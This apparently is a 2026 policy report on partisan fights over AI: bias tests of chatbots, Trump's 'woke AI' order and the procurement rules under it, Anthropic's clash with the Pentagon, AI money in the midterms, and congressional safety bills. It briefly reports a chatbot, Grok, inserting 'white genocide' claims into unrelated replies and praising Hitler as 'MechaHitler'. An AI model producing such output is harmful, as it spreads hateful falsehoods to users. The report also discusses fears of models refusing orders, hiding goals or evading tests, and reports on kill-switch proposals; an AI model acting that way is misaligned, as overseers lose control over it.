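Anthropic's models looked much more balanced in a test the company published in November 2025. Anthropic gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for a Democratic policy and another to argue for the Republican alternative, and checked whether it helped equally with both. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed 95% of the time, Grok 4 96% and GPT-5 89%. These results call for caution because Anthropic wrote the test and had a Claude model mark the answers. But both results could be right, since a model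 may argue well for either party on request and still lean left when nobody asks it to take a side.

Older studies often used forced choice, in which the model must agree or disagree with a series of statements. This can exaggerate a slight lean. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of choosing the left-wing answer to each of 60 statements. A tester who records only its most likely answer to each will count 60 left-wing answers, although an essay by the same model might give both sides nearly equal space. Forced choice also prevents the model from declining to take a position, which is a common response. When Fisher and colleagues gave their neutral chatbot a political quiz, it declined on 76% of the statements.

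Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models' answers to the same quiz changed with the wording and also when the models could write freely. Open-ended tests are closer to what users see, but a person or program then has to judge whether each answer is slanted, and that judge may be slanted too.

The underlying disagreement is about what neutrality means. A model could give each side equal space, reflect the spread of public opinion, decline to take sides or follow the evidence. If a user asks whether fraud decided the 2020 election, giving each side equal space would mislead him, while following the evidence would contradict what many Republicans believe. Evidence can't settle whether abortion is wrong. A model could decline to take sides on that question, but when discussing abortion it would still have to choose between "fetus" and "unborn child".

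### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order that he said would keep "woke Marxist lunacy" out of AI models, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cites the Gemini pictures without naming Google. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

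- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order covers only what the government buys, and it says officials should hesitate to regulate private models. But a company that wants federal customers may not want to maintain a separate model for them, so the order could also affect the models it offers everyone else. The order's neutrality rule is partly a disclosure rule, because a company can comply by publishing its system prompt or other documents that reveal its ideological judgements.

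The budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to change their purchasing rules. At a minimum, agencies must ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a way to report bad answers. Large developers already publish most of this. Agencies can ask for more, including tests that compare how a model answers matched political questions. Hickok (2026) objected that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves.

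Some agencies went further. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires that a model's default answers not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The department can withhold payment from a contractor that fails to correct a breach. The neutrality requirement can conflict with truth-seeking, since a truthful answer about the cause of global warming disadvantages the view that humans are not responsible.

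The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, retreated after complaints. In March 2026 it proposed a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that named DEI as a dogma and licensed the government to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose". A June version dropped both provisions, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause, mandatory for new contracts from October 19, asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and called the original requirement unworkable, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026).

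The Pentagon issued its own contract templates the day after GSA's deadline. In a memo, the Pentagon's purchasing chief reminded staff that compliance is mandatory but let them adapt the wording to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Is the order itself political pressure?

The order's critics say it does what it accuses companies of doing. The only dogma it names is from the left, and its definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which many social scientists study as facts about the world. A company could reasonably fear losing a contract because its model accurately summarized research on racial discrimination in hiring. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* describes Trump's view as the inverse of Biden's. Biden's order told agencies to guard against discrimination by AI.

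The final GSA clause still lets officials test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that she didn't know exactly what this means and that people could read it very differently. She worried that officials could use it to reject companies by labelling their content ideological. Supporters can reply that any customer may decide what to buy, and that taxpayers shouldn't pay for a chatbot that lectures them. That is a good argument for asking for accuracy, but a weaker one for letting the party in power decide what counts as ideology.

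Musk's Grok shows that the problem isn't confined to the left. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its system prompt. That July, after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised, and within days the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Trump signed his order about a week later, and none of its examples of bias involved Grok.

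### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Trump used the word "woke" in a dispute about weapons and surveillance. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on February 26.

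Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that mass surveillance of citizens was incompatible with democracy. The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military action. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) gives the conservative case that the military can't rely on a company whose restrictions might interfere with essential operations. A commander would have reason to worry about a tool that might refuse an order in combat, but the Pentagon could have dealt with that by choosing another supplier.

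Trump instead called Anthropic a radical-left, woke company and told federal agencies to stop using its technology. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department then ordered its removal within 180 days. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes that GSA dropped Anthropic from its contract programmes. The quarrel was over what Anthropic would let the military do, so nobody needed to show that Claude's answers favoured Democrats.

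Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which reached different results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but bars it from telling military contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic. It also bars the government from ordering other agencies to cut ties with the company.

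On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a 2018 procurement law. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude in its systems as a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

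Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems but forbid the wider boycott. They also bear on the charge of censorship, because the First Amendment restricts the government, while private companies can generally choose what they publish. A developer can still abuse its influence over millions of users, but in this dispute a judge found that the government had unlawfully punished a critic.

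### What conservatives make of alignment research

Pollsters rarely ask about alignment research by name, so the effect of the censorship charge on conservatives is hard to measure. It could do real damage, because someone who thinks "alignment" means teaching a machine to behave like a liberal has little reason to fund it, and some conservatives already distrust AI safety groups because of their donors and staff. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

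Other evidence suggests the damage is limited so far. About three months after Trump attacked Anthropic, Republicans and Democrats still rated the company almost equally in the Axios reputation survey. Trump's Action Plan and military directive both treat control over AI systems as a goal. Catholic theologians urged the appeals court to rehear Anthropic's case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, though they don't represent Republican voters.

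Conservatives who suspect that a model has a hidden political slant also need some of the same tools as people who fear that it has a hidden, dangerous goal. Both groups want to know what the developer rewarded in training and whether the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Vought's guidance lets agencies request system prompts and details of training and adversarial testing, which AI safety advocates also want to see.

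The two groups come into conflict when officials treat every refusal as political. GSA's March draft barred models from refusing government requests because of their suppliers' "discretionary policies", with no exception for policies meant to prevent catastrophe. Yet the same draft required contractors to report within seven days any change that weakened a model's safety guardrails.

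## Is AI safety a Democratic project?

David Sacks and other Trump allies say the campaign for AI safety serves Anthropic and the Democrats. This accusation is about the people who warn of catastrophe, so it doesn't depend on whether chatbots are "woke". Republicans who believe the accusation have a reason to dismiss the warnings without looking at the evidence.

### What the accusers say

In October 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay about his fears about AI. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

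A month later Sacks blamed a wider "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion plot by billionaires to manufacture public distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025). In March 2026 MRC Free Speech America (2026) publicised another of his posts, in which he said Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended.

Sacks links the billionaires to effective altruism, a movement that two Oxford philosophers started in 2009 to work out which causes do the most good per dollar. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. Some members, known as longtermists, prioritize protecting future generations, and many of them now work on AI.

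The Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026, after the heads of the AI companies asked for a slowdown. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*). In a memo that circulated in the White House, one of his political advisers wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and cares more about shrimp than about families (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*).

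Anyone can check four parts of this accusation: who funds the safety groups, whom Anthropic hires, who would gain from the rules, and which party's politicians get the money.

### Donors and staff

A few donors do pay for much of the work. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher Sacks cites, has listed hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium, and traces much of their money to a small group of donors. One is Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose charity Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes a similar charge about groups that publish warnings. Sacks also named Sam Bankman-Fried as a backer, but this was out of date because Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange collapsed in 2022 and he went to prison for fraud.

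Moskovitz has spent tens of millions of dollars helping Democratic presidential candidates. In a 2024 survey, 70% of effective altruists leaned left, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). But safety groups have had other donors too, including Elon Musk, who gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Some Democrats also dislike the movement. One party donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs are "crazy".

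The claim that this money created the public's worry has less support. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats until about 2025, which would be surprising if a Democratic campaign had caused the worry. The attacks on effective altruism don't seem to have reassured the public either. Forlini cites a Politico poll from September in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

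Sacks is right about the hiring. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran Biden's AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at his National Security Council, both joined Anthropic in 2025. Some connections are older. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) describes two Open Philanthropy grants to RAND, worth $15.5 million in total, for its chief executive Jason Matheny to spend on AI and biosecurity research. Matheny had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, but left within months. He had earlier run an intelligence research agency under Obama and Trump.

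Open Philanthropy also helped pay for AI fellows who worked in congressional offices. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. His complaint about conflicts of interest is reasonable whichever party the fellows prefer.

Anthropic has also hired Republicans. In February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. Dean Ball went from Trump's staff to OpenAI, and several people from Andreessen Horowitz went into Trump's government. AI companies want people who know how Washington works, so these moves are weak evidence that a party controls any of the companies.

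Anthropic's denials about effective altruism are less convincing. Neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, identifies as a member of the movement. But Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, and Scribner notes that Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

### Who would gain from the rules

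Anthropic could gain from rules that burden smaller rivals or slow the whole industry. Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, who donate to the safety movement, would gain too, because they invested in Anthropic in 2021. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) presents the company's record stock-market debut in November as the culmination of a long campaign to rig the industry's rules in its favour.

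Sacks repeated his charge in August, when the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that people he trusted had heard from Amodei that Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei responded on X. Baker's story is second-hand, so it adds little to the case.

The claim about start-ups is doubtful where a proposal exempts small developers, though start-ups could still pay indirectly if large developers raised their prices. It is also hard to hold one AI company principally responsible for state laws that mostly deal with privacy and fraud.

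Clark called the accusation "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei used JD Vance's words in his reply. Anthropic's best-known defender was the investor Reid Hoffman, who called it "one of the good guys". Hoffman's firm owns part of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). He is also a major Democratic donor, so he probably persuaded few Republicans.

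Since then, Anthropic has lost federal business and spent months fighting the government in court. If it had wanted only favourable rules, it would have had good reason to stay on better terms with a president who can veto them.

Democrats campaigned against the technology industry in 2026. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), by a group that wants tighter rules for large technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements on the subject and cites estimates that campaigns spent $60 million on them. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, but the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. In North Carolina, one advertisement attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for accepting help from an AI super PAC. Democrats seem to have found electricity bills and billionaires more useful campaign topics than extinction, which is some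 evidence against the theory that Anthropic spreads fear of extinction to help them.

### Two campaign networks

Campaign spending is a better test of partisanship than donors' opinions or staff biographies, because super PACs have to report what they spend and on whom. If the AI safety movement were working for the Democratic Party, its money should go mainly to helping Democrats beat Republicans.

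Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

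Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Brockman later dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees objected. Curi (2026) counted more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans among the candidates the network had supported by October in *AI safety money floods into political races*.

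Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes blocking state laws before Congress passes adequate protections. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a third committee works with both.

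Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, because using Anthropic's money for other costs would leave the nonprofit more for campaigning. The nonprofit doesn't publish a list of donors, so outsiders can't trace all the money.

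The networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online. They disagree mainly over pre-emption.

Some smaller groups are more partisan. The Guardrails Alliance, which technology workers support, has raised $11.7 million. Its director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that Republican leaders were at odds with most Americans on AI and that Democrats should step in "boldly". But the group also opposes some Democrats, and other Democrats fear it will help elect Republicans.

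The other side has openly partisan groups too. A former Trump aide started the Innovation Council, which plans a $100 million campaign to promote the president's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). In Kansas, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that praised AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit".

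### Where the money went

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch, which Stan cites. Gage puts the total at $72.3 million. News reports also give a figure of $250 million, but that includes $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

Combining crypto and AI spending can badly mislead. White, who runs the tracker, found that crypto and AI groups together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races. But crypto groups spent more than $64 million of that trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio, a result from which we can learn almost nothing about AI.

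The most expensive contest for the AI groups was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose regulation. Fortune (2026) points out that Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor.

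In the general election, Leading the Future made its biggest bet on a competitive race in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives nearly $4.1 million. White's race-by-race account also includes several smaller sums:

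| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 to $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
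| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Republican Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost the general election |

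Sacks's allies can fairly point out that Public First spent about twelve times as much on Bores as on Marques and Ricketts together. But a Democrat was almost certain to win that Manhattan seat, so the money could affect which Democrat won while barely affecting the balance between the parties. In the listed general-election contests between the parties, Leading the Future spent far more to elect one Republican than Public First spent to defeat one. People in the safety movement do lean Democratic, but its largest campaign network is seeking influence in both parties.

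Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These votes are better evidence of opinion than any candidate's result, because voters were deciding on data centers rather than a politician. However, the votes concern land, power and noise, and someone can oppose a data center without fearing the AI models it runs.

### What the results can't show

Almost any cause with Republican candidates would have done badly in the November 2026 midterms. The Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans, according to Associated Press figures cited by Franzen. They won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) treats the result as a rejection of Trump's agenda and mentions the Iran war and rising costs.

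If a network backs ten Republicans who would each have an even chance in an ordinary year, five should win. If the national mood cuts each one's chance to 20%, only two should win, even if neither the AI issue nor the network's money changes any votes. To measure the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare these candidates with similar Republicans who received none, but there were too few competitive races with AI money for a reliable comparison. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either AI camp in the closest races lost, which suggests that their party mattered more than their position on AI.

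A super PAC's victories can also be misleading. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. White calls this the "back the winners" strategy, in which a super PAC gives modest sums to candidates who are almost sure to win, which earns their goodwill and makes its record look impressive. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

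Many voters also had no way to know that a campaign was about AI. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit mention of AI in it, only support for investing in technology to "defeat China". Gober won his primary, but that isn't evidence that his voters endorsed a position on AI.

In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more named corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*). The question combined AI with data centers, so the result doesn't distinguish fear of the technology from anger about the buildings.

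### How the two sides read the outcome

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The Future of Life Institute's head of US policy also welcomed them in a statement titled *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). Both have an interest in making politicians think that opposing AI rules loses them votes.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided some local contests and ballot measures but not the election as a whole. He still expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry's super PACs. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

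Leading the Future argued before the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build "a broad coalition". The Democrats won, but Hashim expected them to have as many as 56 senators, which would still leave them four short.

Some Republicans now want AI safety to be a Republican issue. Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, admits that his party lost ground on it in 2026. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026), he proposes that Republicans write Trump's September accord with the AI companies into law and use it to win the issue by 2028.

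## How do members of Congress view catastrophic AI risk?

Many members of Congress in both parties now say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Congress has still not passed a law that requires companies to test frontier models or show them to the government. Sean Spicer's plan to write Trump's accord with the AI companies into law would need votes from these members.

### How to tell what members believe

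Speeches are the most plentiful evidence of members' views but also the weakest, because voters are worried about AI and it is easy for a politician to echo them. A statement is more convincing when the speaker has nothing to gain from it. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who was about to retire, said of AI risk in September 2026, "It's not a hoax." Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", according to Raw Story, but that is better evidence of how he reads voters than of how he views the danger.

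Hearings show which questions members want the public to see them asking. Sponsoring a bill takes more work, but a sponsor may know that the leadership will never allow a vote on it, and a cosponsor only has to add their name. Opposing a bill doesn't prove that someone dismisses the danger. Two groups that campaign for AI safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, publicly opposed the most detailed safety bill of 2026, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

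Recorded votes would be the best evidence of members' views, but members have avoided them. In September 2026, senators twice tried to pass AI safety bills by unanimous consent, which fails if anyone objects. One senator objected each time, so the Senate did not record the positions of the other 98.

Counts of statements are also an imperfect measure of members' views. The Republicans who told MS NOW that they took the risk seriously make up about 5% of the party's roughly 270 members of Congress, but reporters don't question a random sample, and members who said nothing may agree with either side.

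### From jobs to superintelligence

At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal read OpenAI's Sam Altman his own warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". Altman told the senators that AI could "go quite wrong" and proposed a federal agency to license powerful models. In July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks.

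Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a one-page framework that September. It would have required developers of models like GPT-4 to get a licence from an independent body, and would have let people sue AI companies for harm. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners that autumn, including one on doomsday scenarios. In May 2024, he and three colleagues released a plan in which they proposed $32 billion a year for research and left most of the rules to committees.

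House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in 2024. Its December report had chapters on subjects from farming to health care but none on catastrophic risk, and it recommended regulating AI step by step through existing agencies.

Members began to discuss superintelligence openly in 2025. At a House hearing on China that June, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would direct officials to consider ways of preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Two years earlier, Blumenthal had assumed that a warning about a threat to human existence referred to jobs.

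### What the main bills would require

| Bill | Sponsors | What developers would have to do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme | Introduced in September 2025; the sponsors asked for a vote a year later |
| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Publish plans for handling catastrophic risks | Introduced in summer 2026; Trahan is revising it |
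| Thune-Klobuchar plan | Senators John Thune (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D) | Assess, report and reduce serious risks | A committee approved an earlier version in 2024; talks stalled in September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Build in a way for people to shut a model down | The sponsors were seeking support in September 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Senator John Kennedy (R) | Build in a similar switch | Rand Paul (R) blocked it on September 16, 2026 |
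| AI Safety Board bill | Senators Mark Warner (D) and Brian Schatz (D) | Meet a new board's standards and give it early access to models | Ted Cruz (R) blocked it on September 29, 2026 |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Officials would test these models for dangers such as loss of control. Companies would have to take part in the tests, but the bill doesn't make release depend on passing them. A company that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. A year of fines at that minimum would total $365 million, or about 0.04% of the $900 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in June.

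Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft in June. It would have required frontier developers to hire licensed auditors to check both that they followed their own plans and that their precautions were adequate. Transformer called it the best and most serious AI safety bill yet, but noted that it could not force a company to follow its auditor's recommendations. A Trahan aide promised the final bill would. The draft would also have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, and the bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced kept that provision.

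Thune's plan would require less of companies and would make testing before release optional. He said in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) that Democrats objected mainly because they wanted mandatory tests and because Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted the Commerce Department to have the power to write rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that went further than Thune's plan. It would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws.

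Warner's bill was the strictest of the Senate plans that reached the floor. It would have required developers to give the board access at least 45 days before release, compared with up to 30 days under Trump's voluntary scheme. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

### September 2026

The warnings from current and former staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reached Congress just before a long election recess. Amodei called Thune, who was Senate majority leader at the time, before publishing his own warning. Thune told Kight that "the threats are real" but also accused some people of "fear mongering".

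Some of the Republicans who spoke to MS NOW usually side with Trump. Ralph Norman of South Carolina said he didn't think the concerns were a hoax, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey warned colleagues not to be "cavalier". Kennedy described a "Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species and no longer work for people. Hawley and Nick Langworthy of New York said Congress had a legitimate role in regulating the technology.

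Other Republicans thought the companies were after money, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). They seemed to trust the technology but not the firms that make it. Kennedy doubted that his party would act. "There's no appetite in my caucus," he told Fox News after Paul blocked his bill, in a report WFMD carried as *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

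Johnson defended Trump by narrowing the hoax to the claim that everyone will be dead in ten years. He described the alarm as the sort of catastrophe that people create before an election. He said AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. After passing a bill on the electricity costs of data centers, the House left for six weeks anyway.

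Hawley went furthest among Republican senators. He opened an inquiry into AI's "existential risk", and he and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders demanding a vote on their bill, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". In The Washington Post on September 29, he called for mandatory national-security tests before AI systems are released.

In the Senate, Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee, a temporary body created for one subject. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Lieu was privately urging Democratic leaders to set up a similar committee in the House if Democrats won the chamber. Such a committee could question Anthropic about biology, OpenAI about hacking and the Pentagon about weapons in one investigation, though select committees usually can't send bills to the floor.

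Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee until 2015, also called for a slowdown, but he wasn't in Congress at the time. He lost his Senate race to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who had called for an independent agency to police AI companies.

Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the talks on Thune's plan the most likely route to a law that year, but they had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed this in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

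### What the new majority plans

Democrats take over the committees in January 2027. They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models, companies' liability for harm and the electricity costs of data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Schumer, who expects to be majority leader again, listed electricity costs among his priorities two days after the election. Electricity costs are a safer subject for the party than extinction, because its members disagree about the Sanders-Casar ban.

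The likely committee chairs have said more about their aims than about particular rules. Zoe Lofgren of California, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", a goal broad enough that Cruz could share it. She showed more specific concerns in October, when she and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security and report cases in which their AI had done things its designers did not intend. The companies could ignore a letter from the minority more easily than a subpoena.

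Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. She opposes a light-touch law and wants strong federal standards with independent testing. The two demands that held up Thune's plan could therefore become the majority's starting point. That may produce a stronger bill, but it will make Republican votes harder to get.

Trahan has the most detailed plan. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she writes that the requirements of the FRONTIER Act once seemed the most a Republican Congress would accept and are now the minimum. Her revised version would place independent evaluators inside the largest labs and make developers report near misses as well as serious incidents. It would also let the government order specific fixes, or pause a model if its developer failed to deal with a catastrophic risk. This authority is close to what Trump's June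 order ruled out, and Obernolte's support for the original bill doesn't commit him to it.

### Why concern has produced so little law

Trump's opposition can't fully explain why Congress hasn't passed a moderate AI safety bill. Biden was president during the 2023 hearings and Schumer's forums and would probably have signed such a bill, but Congress never sent him one.

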